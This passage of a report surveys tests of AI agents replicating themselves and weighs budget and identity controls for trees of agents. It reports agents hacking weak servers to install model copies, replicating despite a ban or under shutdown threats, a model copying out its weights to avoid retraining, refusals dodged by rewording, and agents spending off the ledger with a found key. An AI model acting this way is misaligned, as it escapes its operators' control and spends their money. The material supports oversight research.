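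In an experiment that comes closer to testing disobedience, Zhang and colleagues repeated the overload task but told agents they were not permitted to consume any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Qwen3-32b without extended reasoning still replicated in 90 per cent of trials. The paper's text says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 replicating in every trial, although never beyond what the task required.

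The researchers then threatened to shut down and replace the agent if it failed. The replication rate of o4-mini rose from 20 to 30 per cent, which they interpret as a sign that survival pressure can override a constraint. With ten trials, that rise is only one more trial in which it replicated. The agents that ignored the ban without any threat are stronger evidence, but the ban conflicted with the task, and they may simply have given the task priority.

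Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present the test with disappearing instances again in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the same Shanghai laboratory. The two papers share several authors and report largely the same numbers, so the second adds little independent support. Liu and colleagues examined newer models such as GPT-5.2 for other risks but did not include them in this test.

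Their logs of individual trials still show what the overuse looked like. Qwen-2.5-72b kept raising the number of instances in the original deployment to nine while the automatic process kept removing them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a new deployment of three instances, which was enough. It then saw that the number in the old deployment was still falling and created another new deployment. The agent seems to have misunderstood whether its job was finished. Supporters of the error-and-waste view could fairly cite this case as evidence.

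The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on individual skills they would need to replicate themselves, such as obtaining computing power. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success on these tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. It cautioned that the improvement had appeared "only in controlled, simplified environments", and it had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

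A model with a 60 per cent success rate on components could complete the whole chain much less often. If four stages each succeeded 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. Results also depend on how success is counted. Air and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks in AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, but by a measure that counts a success if any of ten attempts works. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of single attempts passes that measure about half the time.

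Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested several stages as one continuous task. They instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there. The Qwen agents copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT agents, which had no access to their own weights, installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B.

| Agent's model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate excluding refusals |
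|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6 to 81 per cent took nine months. Counting refusals as failures makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 falls from 33 to about 15 per cent, while Opus 4.6 stays above 70. Refusals are a weak defence, because the researchers found that rewording the request could often avoid them.

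The models improved mostly at the steps after the break-in. All three Claude models gained full control of the target in at least 97 per cent of the runs they didn't refuse, which suggests the target was easy. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the model's files. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them but couldn't get the copy to respond, and Opus 4.6 generally did both. Customers also pay for coding agents to install and repair software, so developers can hardly avoid improving these skills.

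The Qwen agents delegated the copying to a sub-agent, and Air and colleagues found that more of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed at this hand-off than at any other step. Of the 30 runs that gained control of the target, only 15 started a sub-agent, and 12 of those sub-agents found the files to copy.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through four rented machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the initial instruction. In a larger series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell to 9 per cent at the second target and 6 per cent at the third, where the weaknesses were different. At 6 per cent, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to make another.

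These experiments cover obtaining computing power and running a copy, but not earning money or surviving for weeks. The targets were also unusually weak. Each had a single known type of flaw and no active defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues did not test finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable processors, which they think is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

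Three months earlier, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had assessed agents' abilities more cautiously in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They wrote that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. They judged that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour.

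The two findings are compatible because each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, and a model can become good at an hour's work while remaining poor at running a business for a month. But the newer results weaken any claim that agents cannot yet make a working copy.

### Why sceptics doubt that agents would escape

No evaluation described so far found an agent replicating on its own initiative. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, and Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a job in which extra copies helped. Air and colleagues cite an experiment that applied stronger pressure. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its own weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. Air and colleagues accept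 that current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate.

AISI found no spontaneous attempts, which supports the sceptics, but its tests covered models released up to October 2025. The finding also depends on models behaving in tests as they would in ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish the two. A test could understate the danger if a model recognises it and behaves more cautiously, or overstate the danger if the model plays along with an obviously staged threat.

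The doubt about motive is much weaker if a person starts the process. Air and colleagues consider criminals and states that release replicating agents, perhaps to steal information or to keep access to computers they have broken into. Calling these agents rogue is a little misleading because someone released them deliberately, but nobody accountable pays for them or can reliably stop them. A model's refusals offer little protection, because someone with an open-weight model can retrain it to comply.

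The practical obstacles apply no matter who starts the process. Grey and Segerie list identity checks, realistic security measures and the difficulty of keeping a deployment running among the barriers that stopped the models of 2025. An agent without a passport or company registration may be unable to rent powerful machines from a provider that checks its customers. It may find it just as hard to open a bank account, which it would need to keep the money it earned.

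Earning more than the rent could also be harder than the growth example suggests. If a copy runs an open-weight model, anyone else can rent the same processor and offer the same service. Competition would tend to push the price towards the running cost, and a rogue copy would also have to pay to hide itself and replace closed accounts. On this reasoning, *r* would settle close to *c* and the population would barely grow. This argument is weaker for fraud and extortion, where honest competitors don't set the price, and it hardly applies to stolen servers. But crime attracts attention, so a larger share of copies would be shut down.

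Long-term reliability may be the hardest requirement. If a copy has a 5 per cent chance each day of a fault it can't repair, its chance of lasting 30 days is 21 per cent. In the growth example, such faults alone would cut the daily increase from 10 per cent to about 5. Copies could repair one another, though a flaw in the shared model or harness might affect them all at once.

Grey and Segerie compare the weeks-long tasks that replication is thought to require with GPT-5's performance in 2025, when it succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly four months for the length of task that agents can complete. At that rate, agents would succeed half the time on 80-hour tasks, or two working weeks, around the spring of 2027. However, the test tasks have a clear end point and no opponent, and an agent that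 fails half of its two-week tasks would still struggle to pay rent every day.

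## The case for budgets passed down from parent to sub-agent

An agent that takes more than its task needs, by mistake or by design, usually starts by spending its operator's money. Budgets passed down from parent to sub-agent limit that spending across the whole delegation tree. Each agent can spend or lend only what its parent lent it, so whoever funds the first agent caps the total without knowing how many sub-agents there will be.

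The rule is easy to state and prove, but harder to enforce in software when many agents spend at once and the cost of a call is unknown until it finishes.

### From computational markets to agent budgets

The idea is much older than language models. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that programs on a network should buy and sell processor time, storage and one another's services. They called such systems agoric, after the agora, the marketplace in Greek cities. In a companion paper from the same year, programs would bid for processor time at auction and pay rent for the memory they occupied, so a program that nobody funded would eventually lose its place in memory.

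Carl Waldspurger and colleagues built a market of this kind and described it in *Spawn* (1992). Idle workstations auctioned their time, and tasks bid for it with money that came originally from a user. A task that split its work funded the subtasks out of its own money, and those could fund further subtasks. The user could therefore influence how much of the network a large computation used by deciding how much money to give it.

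Agent budgets keep this way of funding subtasks but mostly do without the auctions. Miller and Drexler also wanted programs to earn money by selling services. Agent budgets usually leave this out, which makes oversight easier, because an agent that can earn credits can spend more than its parent lent it.

### Why the rule limits the whole tree

If an agent with budget *B* spends *s* itself and gives its *k* sub-agents budgets *b*₁ to *b*ₖ, budget conservation requires that

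*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

This rule compares each agent only with its own sub-agents, but it also limits spending by all of the agent's descendants. Let *T* be the total that an agent and all its descendants spend, and let *B* be the agent's budget. Induction on the size of the tree shows that *T* ≤ *B*.

An agent without sub-agents has *T* = *s*, and the rule requires *s* ≤ *B*. Now suppose the claim holds for every tree with up to *h* levels, and consider a tree with one more level. Each sub-agent of the first agent heads a tree with at most *h* levels, so sub-agent *i* and its descendants spend a total *T*ᵢ of at most *b*ᵢ. Adding these up gives

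*T* = *s* + *T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ ≤ *s* + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ ≤ *B*

The claim therefore holds for a tree of any finite depth. It also holds for any resource that adds up, such as tokens, tool calls or dollars, if the ledger keeps a separate balance for each. Passing budgets down also limits the damage from an orphaned sub-agent, which can spend only what remains of its loan unless it has another source of credit.

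Suppose a root agent, the first in the tree, receives 100 credits. It spends 10, lends 50 to agent A and 30 to agent B, and keeps 10. Agent A spends 10 and lends 20 each to its sub-agents A1 and A2. A1 finishes its job for 15 credits and returns 5 to A. B and A2 haven't spent anything yet.

| Agent | Received | Spent | Lent | Returned to parent | Balance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 10 | 80 | – | 10 |
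| A | 50 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| A1 | 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The agents have spent 35 credits and have 65 left, for a total of 100. Agent A can spend the 5 credits A1 returned or lend them to a new sub-agent, but they must leave A1's account at the moment A receives them. If A1's account still showed 5 credits, the agents could spend 105 in total, and every parent's own sums would still look right.

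### How two agents spend the same credits

A could instead let A1 and A2 draw on its remaining 40 credits as one shared balance. If each makes a call that costs 30, both may find 40 credits before either records a cost, and together they spend 60. This is the delegation fan-out fault from Khan's catalogue. Each sub-agent in effect had a budget of 40, which breaks the rule because A's own 10 plus two budgets of 40 is 90, more than the 50 allowed.

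The ledger may not show the overrun. If each sub-agent writes back the balance it read minus its own cost, both write 10, and the ledger shows 10 credits left when A is 20 over. A could then spend those 10, and the tree could spend 130 credits on a budget of 100. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes a similar case in which two copies of a ledger are disconnected from each other. Each copy allows an agent to spend the same last unit, and when the copies merge, the ledger shows a plausible balance of zero.

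Programmers call this kind of error a race. Agent A can prevent it by giving each sub-agent 20 credits, but then neither can afford a call that costs 30. Alternatively, the ledger can check the balance and subtract the cost in a single step that no other agent can interrupt. A lock does this by making other agents wait. A1's request would then reduce the balance to 10 before the ledger processed A2's request, which it would reject.

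### Reserving before a call and settling afterwards

A ledger can't subtract the cost of a language model call before the call is made, because the cost isn't known yet. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) points out that an operator learns how many tokens a call has used only when the call has finished.

Khan's software in *Token Budgets* deals with this by reserving the most a call is likely to cost. It estimates the input from the length of the request, adds a safety margin and allows for the longest answer the caller will accept. It subtracts this amount from the balance, or refuses the call if the balance is too low. After the call, it reads the provider's usage report and returns the difference. If A1 reserves 30 of the shared 40 credits and its call costs only 8, the other 22 go back. The balance rises to 32, so A2 can reserve 30.

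As long as each reservation is estimated high enough to cover its call, the total cost can't exceed the total reserved, which can't exceed the budget. Khan reports no overruns in 160 live runs at several settings of the model's randomness, and no wrongly refused calls.

Khan also reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. The budget was 60 units, each a thousandth of a cent. With the main test prompt, each call cost 23 units and the software estimated 31. In the unprotected version, each sub-agent checked the balance before its call and recorded the cost afterwards.

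| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Average spending | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected shared counter, Python | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Locked shared counter, Python | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget, Rust | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Divided budget, Rust | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Locked shared counter, Rust | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

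The abstract mentions three disciplined versions that never exceeded their budget, including the locked Python counter, while the full results list four. These results are not equally informative. With a budget of 100, even the unprotected version would have stayed within budget, because three calls cost only 69. The locked Rust counter ran with a much shorter prompt that cost 1 unit per call, so it couldn't have overspent either. The divided budget of 60 gave each sub-agent 20 units, which was less than the estimate, so the software refused all three and they did no work.

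The locked Python counter was therefore the only version that got some work done while preventing an overrun that would otherwise have happened. It completed one call, although the budget could have paid for two. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, so the 30 runs were close to one run repeated 30 times. The experiment shows how the race works and how to stop it, but not how often it occurs in practice.

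With the two versions that divide budgets, the programmer doesn't have to remember to use a lock. Rust's compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and Khan defined a budget as a value that a program can hand over but not copy, so a parent that has given its budget to one sub-agent can't give it to another. The compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the race in Rust. But none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of overruns is a Rust project, so most developers would have to rely on a lock.

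### What caution costs

When a call reserves more credits than it needs, the operator doesn't pay for the excess, but other agents can't use it until the call ends. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average. The median was only 2.5 times, so some very high reservations pulled up the average. With 60 credits and calls that cost 1 credit each, reserving 6.2 credits per call would let nine calls run at once instead of 60.

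Better estimates reduce the waste. An adaptive method lowered the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost. Counting the tokens exactly with the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, lowered reservations to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost. But the count took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, so an agent making 100 calls in a row would wait an extra 90 to 170 seconds.

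A small trial shows how over-reservation can stop work early. Khan added the budget software to Rig, a Rust framework for building agents, and gave an agent 40 tasks and $0.05. The agent completed 22 tasks for $0.0404 before the software refused the remaining 18. The average task cost about $0.0018, so the remaining $0.0096 could have paid for roughly five more. But the software reserved around $0.0104 per task, about 5.6 times the actual cost, so it could not approve another.

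Khan then let four sub-agents share $0.05. Together they stayed within the limit, but they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls because credits went to whichever asked first. A shared pool caps total spending but doesn't reserve credits for each sub-agent, so one stuck in a loop could use up the credits that the others need.

Dividing the budget protects each share, but parents then have to guess what each sub-agent will need, and if they guess cautiously, the safety margins compound at each level. In the earlier tree of 156 agents, each agent above the lowest level starts five others. If each agent's own work costs 1 credit and every budget is 20 per cent larger than its holder expects to need, including the budgets it hands down, the root needs 311 credits for work that costs 156. A shared pool with the same margin would need 187.

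Unspent credits come back, so an operator may not mind lending too much. But agents could also spend the 155 spare credits on something unauthorised without reaching a limit. Tight budgets leave fewer credits to misuse, but they may stop honest agents before they finish.

### What five systems guarantee, and when they check

Budget systems differ mainly in when they check spending. Ye and Tan's software checks it after each action. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the whole plan before any model runs.

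| System | What it keeps within the limit | When it checks | How it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talluri and colleagues | Planned budgets for six resources | Before the first model call | Speed and planning tests on a stand-in for coding benchmarks |
| *L3M* | Model calls lent to sub-agents | When a parent makes loans | Machine-checked proof, with no budget experiment |
| Khan | Costs as the provider reports them | Before each call | Live calls, simulation and compiler tests |
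| Ye and Tan | Budgets handed out, and further actions after an overrun | Between actions | 50 trials with three agents, among others |
| *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* | Paid actions, even if messages fail | Before each action, then until its outcome is certain | Model checking and crash tests with two processes |

An advantage of the early check by Talluri and colleagues is that rejecting an over-budget plan uses no resources. Their software decides which sub-agents a coding job needs and gives each one a budget of steps, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and hand-offs. It then compares the sub-agents' budgets with their parent's on all six measures.

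The paper's own illustration shows how easily such a plan can go wrong. The top agent has a budget of 30 steps and 100 tool calls, and all of it is allocated to its three sub-agents. The formal definition also counts the parent's own use against that budget, so the top agent couldn't take a single step itself.

The proof also assumes that every tool has a fixed cost. If costs vary at random, the guarantee covers only average spending, so a single run can exceed the budget. A check on a plan covers only the sub-agents in that plan, so if an agent decides halfway through a job to start more, the software has to check again.

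*L3M* avoids estimating by counting fuel in model calls, each of which counts as one. A call with 200,000 tokens of context therefore uses no more fuel than a call with 2,000, so the fuel limit doesn't determine the bill. Its developers wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about the program itself. They proved that when a parent makes a batch of loans, the loans and the parent's remaining fuel together don't exceed the parent's limit.

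That proof covers one batch. Extending it to a whole run would require another proof about later loans and returned fuel. The developers also ran agents on 37 tasks, but only to measure how much the agents could do with restricted tools and what it cost to have a second model review risky calls. If the operator sets no fuel limit, the provider's bill is the only limit on a session.

### Checking after the money has gone

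Ye and Tan start from a reported case in late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. At a steady rate, that is about $178 an hour, so a $100 budget would have ended the loop in a little over half an hour. Checking spending between actions would have been frequent enough to enforce that limit.

In this design, an operator can hold back 10 to 15 per cent of the total budget for unexpected costs and divide the rest among the agents either equally, in proportion to their expected work, or after considering their requests. When an agent finishes, its unused credits return to a pool for the others.

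Tests of this approach on 50 research topics, with a team of three agents for each, reportedly found no violations of budget conservation. But in one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The check for violations compared the total budget with the budgets handed out, not with what the agents spent, so software that refuses to hand out too much will always pass, even if an agent overspends.

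A 15 per cent reserve in a team budget of 100,000 tokens would be 15,000, slightly less than the overrun of 16,000. Savings by the other two agents might well make up the difference, but savings might not be enough if many agents overran at once.

In another experiment, two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With budgets, average use fell by 90 per cent, from 34,606 to 3,461 tokens. But the budgeted agents also had at most three rounds of revision instead of six, and their prompts included the amount they had left, so the reduction can't all be due to the budget. They solved 37 problems, compared with 42 without limits. That difference could be due to chance, or stopping agents early could have led them to solve fewer problems.

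Khan describes Agent Contracts as refusing calls in advance, which conflicts with Ye and Tan's own account. Khan's description may reflect the test set-up more than the system's normal behaviour. In one comparison, the published wrapper failed in every trial, so Khan used parts of the software directly and enforced the limit around the model calls.

Khan also compared the Rust software with five existing tools on an agent that had a $0.02 budget and kept retrying a failed step. All five tools let the agent exceed the budget in all 30 runs, while Khan's software never did. Three of the five limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit the cost of each step. The other two tracked the cost but checked it only after each call.

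The two-cent budget makes the advantage look larger than it often is, because one extra call can use up a large part of it. An operator with a $100 budget would hardly notice an extra call. The difference matters more in a large tree of agents. If 125 agents were each in the middle of a 50-cent call when the budget ran out, the overrun would be $62.50. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did just as well as Khan's Rust software, so small operators don't need anything elaborate.

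### When a reply never arrives

Reserving works as long as the ledger eventually records the outcome of each call, but on a network it may not. Suppose a parent has two credits, each good for one payment, and lends one each to workers A and B. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. After a while the parent assumes that A has failed, takes back the credit and lends it to B, which pays again. Then A's payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, although every loan was within the rules.

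A longer wait doesn't solve this, because a lost request and a delayed reply look the same to the parent. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation*, published in October 2026, proposes that a credit stay unavailable until somebody knows the outcome. Before a worker sends a request, the ledger records the most the request could cost. The request then goes through a gateway, a program between the agents and the paid service. The credit becomes available again only if the gateway proves that the payment didn't happen and blocks it from happening later. If nobody can find out whether the payment happened, the credit is permanently lost.

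At any moment, the credits must satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + forfeited = issued

The uncertain credits are the new element. Most ledgers record a call as either paid for or not, so they miss the three payments in the example, whose status was temporarily neither.

If part of the network loses contact with the rest, agents on both sides might spend the same credit twice if they keep drawing from a shared pool. They can safely continue only with credits they were given beforehand, and agents without any have to wait until the connection returns. An operator with agents on several continents therefore has a stronger reason to divide budgets than one whose agents all run on a single machine.

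The tests covered small cases thoroughly. A model checker and a separately written program each worked through possible sequences of events, and the researchers also crashed two processes that shared a database. The tests caught planted faults, including a version that refunded credits after a timeout. The researchers didn't test the design with commercial models or in a working business. The design would also require every paid service to have a gateway that could confirm what had happened.

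### Spending that a budget doesn't cover

Some models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the provider charges for it even if the customer never sees it. According to Khan, the usual limit on answer length doesn't apply to this reasoning. A reservation based on that limit can therefore be too low, and early estimates have been wrong by a factor of ten. Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits as the main control for these models, with the budget as a backup. This exception is substantial because many of the most capable agents use such models.

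The ledger also relies on the provider's report of what each call used. Khan cites four fault reports about missing usage figures, and a call cancelled midway may never produce a final figure. If every report were 10 per cent too low, agents with a budget of $100 could run up charges of about $111. An operator can avoid this by never returning the unused part of a reservation, but then most of the budget may go unspent. A price rise during a job would cause a similar error, because the reservations would still use the old price.

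The most serious gap is spending that never reaches the ledger. The proof of budget conservation adds up only the ledger's entries, so it holds no matter how much an agent spends elsewhere. In the example with 100 credits, agent B might find the company's access key in a file and call the model directly. It could then spend 400 credits while the ledger still showed its balance of 30.

An operator can close part of this gap by keeping the real keys in the gateway and giving agents only the right to send it requests. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* explicitly requires this for its guarantee. *L3M* moves partway toward it by restricting which programs an agent can run and which hosts it can contact, but its claims exclude agents with an unrestricted command line.

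Neither measure affects resources that agents obtain from someone else. In the earlier example of rogue replication, a new copy cost $60 to start, so a sub-agent with a $20 loan couldn't pay for one from its budget. But it wouldn't need to borrow anything if it ran the copy on an unprotected server it found on the internet.

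## The case for giving every agent an identity and an accountable owner

A budget limits what a tree of agents can spend, and its ledger shows how much they have spent. An overseer who finds an unexpected payment also needs to know which agent made it and on whose authority. Supporters of identity schemes therefore want every running agent to have its own identifier and a named person accountable for it. They also point out that spending is a poor measure of some kinds of harm, since an agent can delete a customer database for less than a cent.

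*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three requirements for such a scheme. Authentication confirms who is calling, authorisation determines what the caller may do, and auditability lets everyone involved check that nobody has altered the claims and credentials.

### Two kinds of attribution

Reid and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attribution, and an overseer can have either without the other. Causal attribution identifies the agent that caused an outcome, while principal attribution traces that agent's authority back to an accountable person or organisation.

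Suppose a log shows that a service account, a login meant for software, deleted a customer database. Three teams share the account, and each runs four agents on it, so the overseer has twelve possible agents and three possible managers. If each team had its own account, the overseer would know which manager to call but not which of the team's four agents deleted the database. If each agent had its own identifier but nobody had recorded the owners, the overseer could identify the agent but not the person accountable for it.

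Organisations commonly run AI agents on shared accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of the organisations relied on shared or generic service accounts for their agents, and 31 per cent said that agents sometimes worked under a human user's identity. The association's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), says that 68 per cent couldn't clearly tell human from agent activity. *AI Agent Overload* has "very clearly" instead of "clearly", so the 68 per cent may include people who can tell them apart fairly well.

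Giving agents separate identifiers doesn't always settle what caused an outcome. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file named like an export of the list, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it. Each agent had its own computer and email account, so investigators could establish who did what, but whether o3 or Sonnet caused the wasted days is still a matter of judgement.

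### From identifiers to signed delegation

Before many companies used agents, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Visibility into AI Agents* that an agent's important outputs, such as its requests to outside services, should carry an identifier. An "agent card" could add the agent's goals and permissions, its user and developer, and whether a person or another agent had started it. They warned that stopping an agent might also require stopping its sub-agents, and that nobody had a way to tell when an agent had created one.

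Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance, defined there as roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A new instance's ID could also link to the instance that created it. If one instance ran an influence campaign by creating hundreds of others, each aimed at a single person, investigators could trace them all back to it.

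Existing identifiers were too coarse for this. A user account lumps together all of one user's agents, and an access key usually identifies a user or device at only one service. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same criticism of tokens issued under OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access to somebody's account. (These tokens are digital permits, not the tokens that models process.) An OAuth token can't link sub-agents' activities to the agent that created them. That link matters because an agent could split a harmful task into parts and give each part to a different sub-agent.

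Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that move money or contact people. By late 2025 the discussion had shifted to adapting existing login standards. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a report for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) argues that agents should act under explicit delegation instead of impersonating users. Under delegation, the agent presents a token that identifies both itself and the employee who authorized it.

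When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, it should pass on a narrower version of its own permissions. South describes two ways to do this. The agent can ask a central server to issue a token with the narrower permissions, which adds a delay but makes the token easier to cancel. Or it can derive the token without contacting the server, using a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits. This suits fast-growing trees of agents but makes the tokens harder to cancel.

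### One request through three levels of agents

The purchasing manager who wanted forty suppliers compared might next ask for samples from the best one. The manager approves the job at 9 am, and three agents carry it out.

| Agent | Identifier | Started by | Permissions | Credential expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | buy-7 | The manager | Read supplier files and place and pay for orders up to $5,000 | 5 pm |
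| Ordering agent | buy-7/2 | buy-7 | Place and pay for orders with one supplier, up to $800 | Noon |
| Payment agent | buy-7/2/1 | buy-7/2 | Make one payment to that supplier, up to $800 | 10.30 am |

The manager is the named owner of all three. Each sub-agent's identifier begins with its parent's, a convention that *L3M* also uses, so anyone reading a log can see which agents it descends from. The signatures on the credentials prove that an identifier is genuine. They are needed because any program could write "buy-7/2/1" in a request.

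At 10.15 the payment agent asks the payment service to send the supplier $720. The service verifies the signatures, which link the payment agent to the ordering agent, the ordering agent to the coordinator, and the coordinator to the manager. It checks that each agent's permissions don't exceed its parent's and that no credential in the chain has expired. It then checks with the company's authorisation server that the manager's approval still stands. If every check passes, it sends the money and logs the manager's name with the three agents' identifiers. An investigator could later read both kinds of attribution from that one entry.

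If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions at the three levels, the service requires that *P*₃ ⊆ *P*₂ ⊆ *P*₁, so an agent can have only permissions that its parent also has. As with budget conservation, the service can limit the whole chain by comparing each agent only with its parent. The ordering agent can't create a sub-agent that pays a different supplier, even if somebody tricks it into trying.

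The last check, with the authorisation server, matters when the manager changes their mind. If the manager cuts the limit to $500 at 10.10, the payment agent still holds an unexpired credential for $800, and only a fresh check would stop the payment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

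A fresh check also helps against the confused deputy problem, in which an agent uses its own permissions on behalf of another agent that lacks them. For example, the coordinator might have a second sub-agent that may only read suppliers' websites. If one site contains hidden text requesting an urgent deposit, the sub-agent could pass the request to the payment agent. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly prone to this failure because developers don't generally train them to question the authority behind an instruction. The payment agent's narrow permissions would limit the loss to $800, but to prevent it, the service would have to determine where the request came from and whether the manager had approved it.

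People can't perform these checks by hand. In South's example, an agent managing an advertising budget turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. Anyone asked to approve each call would soon approve them all without reading. The manager therefore has to set a policy in advance. Software checks each privileged action against that policy before it happens, and should contact a person only about unusual requests. The fresh check is only as good as the policy, so if the manager had carelessly allowed payments to any supplier, every check would succeed.

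### Stopping orphaned sub-agents

If the coordinator crashes or the manager cancels it, the ordering and payment agents may keep running as orphaned sub-agents, because they are separate instances with their own credentials. Reid and colleagues recommend a stop order that passes down the tree, a time limit on each agent, and a cap on how many agents can run at once.

When *L3M* passes a stop order down the tree, it retires the deepest agents first. If something interrupts the process, no agent is left running without its parent. However, a parent that is still running might replace its retired sub-agents, so an operator who retires agents in this order should first withdraw the whole tree's permission to start new ones.

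The order also has to reach every service that accepts the agents' credentials. South calls this problem largely unsolved, especially where agents derive tokens without contacting a central server. A user can cancel the first agent's access but has no clear way to cancel all the tokens derived from it at once. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify one another of cancellations in near real time, but it works only between organisations that have adopted it.

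Expiring credentials limit the damage when a stop order fails. If *N* orphans each spend *r* dollars a minute and their credentials have *t* minutes left, they can spend at most

*N* × *r* × *t*

Forty orphaned agents that each spend $2 a minute would spend $800 with ten minutes left and $38,400 with eight hours left, or less if their budgets ran out first.

The calculation assumes that a sub-agent's credential expires no later than its parent's. Suppose instead that every credential lasts an hour from when it is issued. An agent with one minute left could start a sub-agent with a full hour, and the sub-agent could do the same 59 minutes later. After 24 such handovers, agents could still be working more than a day after the manager had approved one hour of work. With the rule, every credential in the tree expires by the time the first agent's does. The rule also follows from the idea of delegation,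 since an agent cannot delegate authority for a time when it will have none.

Short-lived credentials are inconvenient for long jobs. An agent with a three-hour task and ten-minute credentials needs 17 renewals. If the server that issues them fails, honest agents also stop working. South also doubts that time limits suit very fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. An agent making 100 calls a minute could make 1,000 before a ten-minute credential expired, but a 50-call limit would stop it after 30 seconds.

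The formula also assumes that the number of orphans stays the same. If each of the 40 orphans started one more agent after five minutes, they could spend $400 in the first half of the ten minutes and $800 in the second, or $1,200 in total. A cap of 40 agents would keep the total at $800. But a cap counts orphans and useful agents alike, so if the company allowed 100 agents, 40 orphans would leave room for only 60 others. A manager might at least notice that new jobs were failing to start.

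Letting a credential expire doesn't stop anything that can run without it. A rented server keeps adding to the bill after the credential used to order it has expired, and agents running an open-weight model on an office workstation may need no credential at all. An operator therefore has to shut down whatever the agents set up, as well as end their access. South similarly distinguishes between revoking an agent's credentials and removing its identity from every system. If the operator only revokes the credentials, the agent's registration may remain, and someone could reuse it later.

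### How many organisations can list their agents

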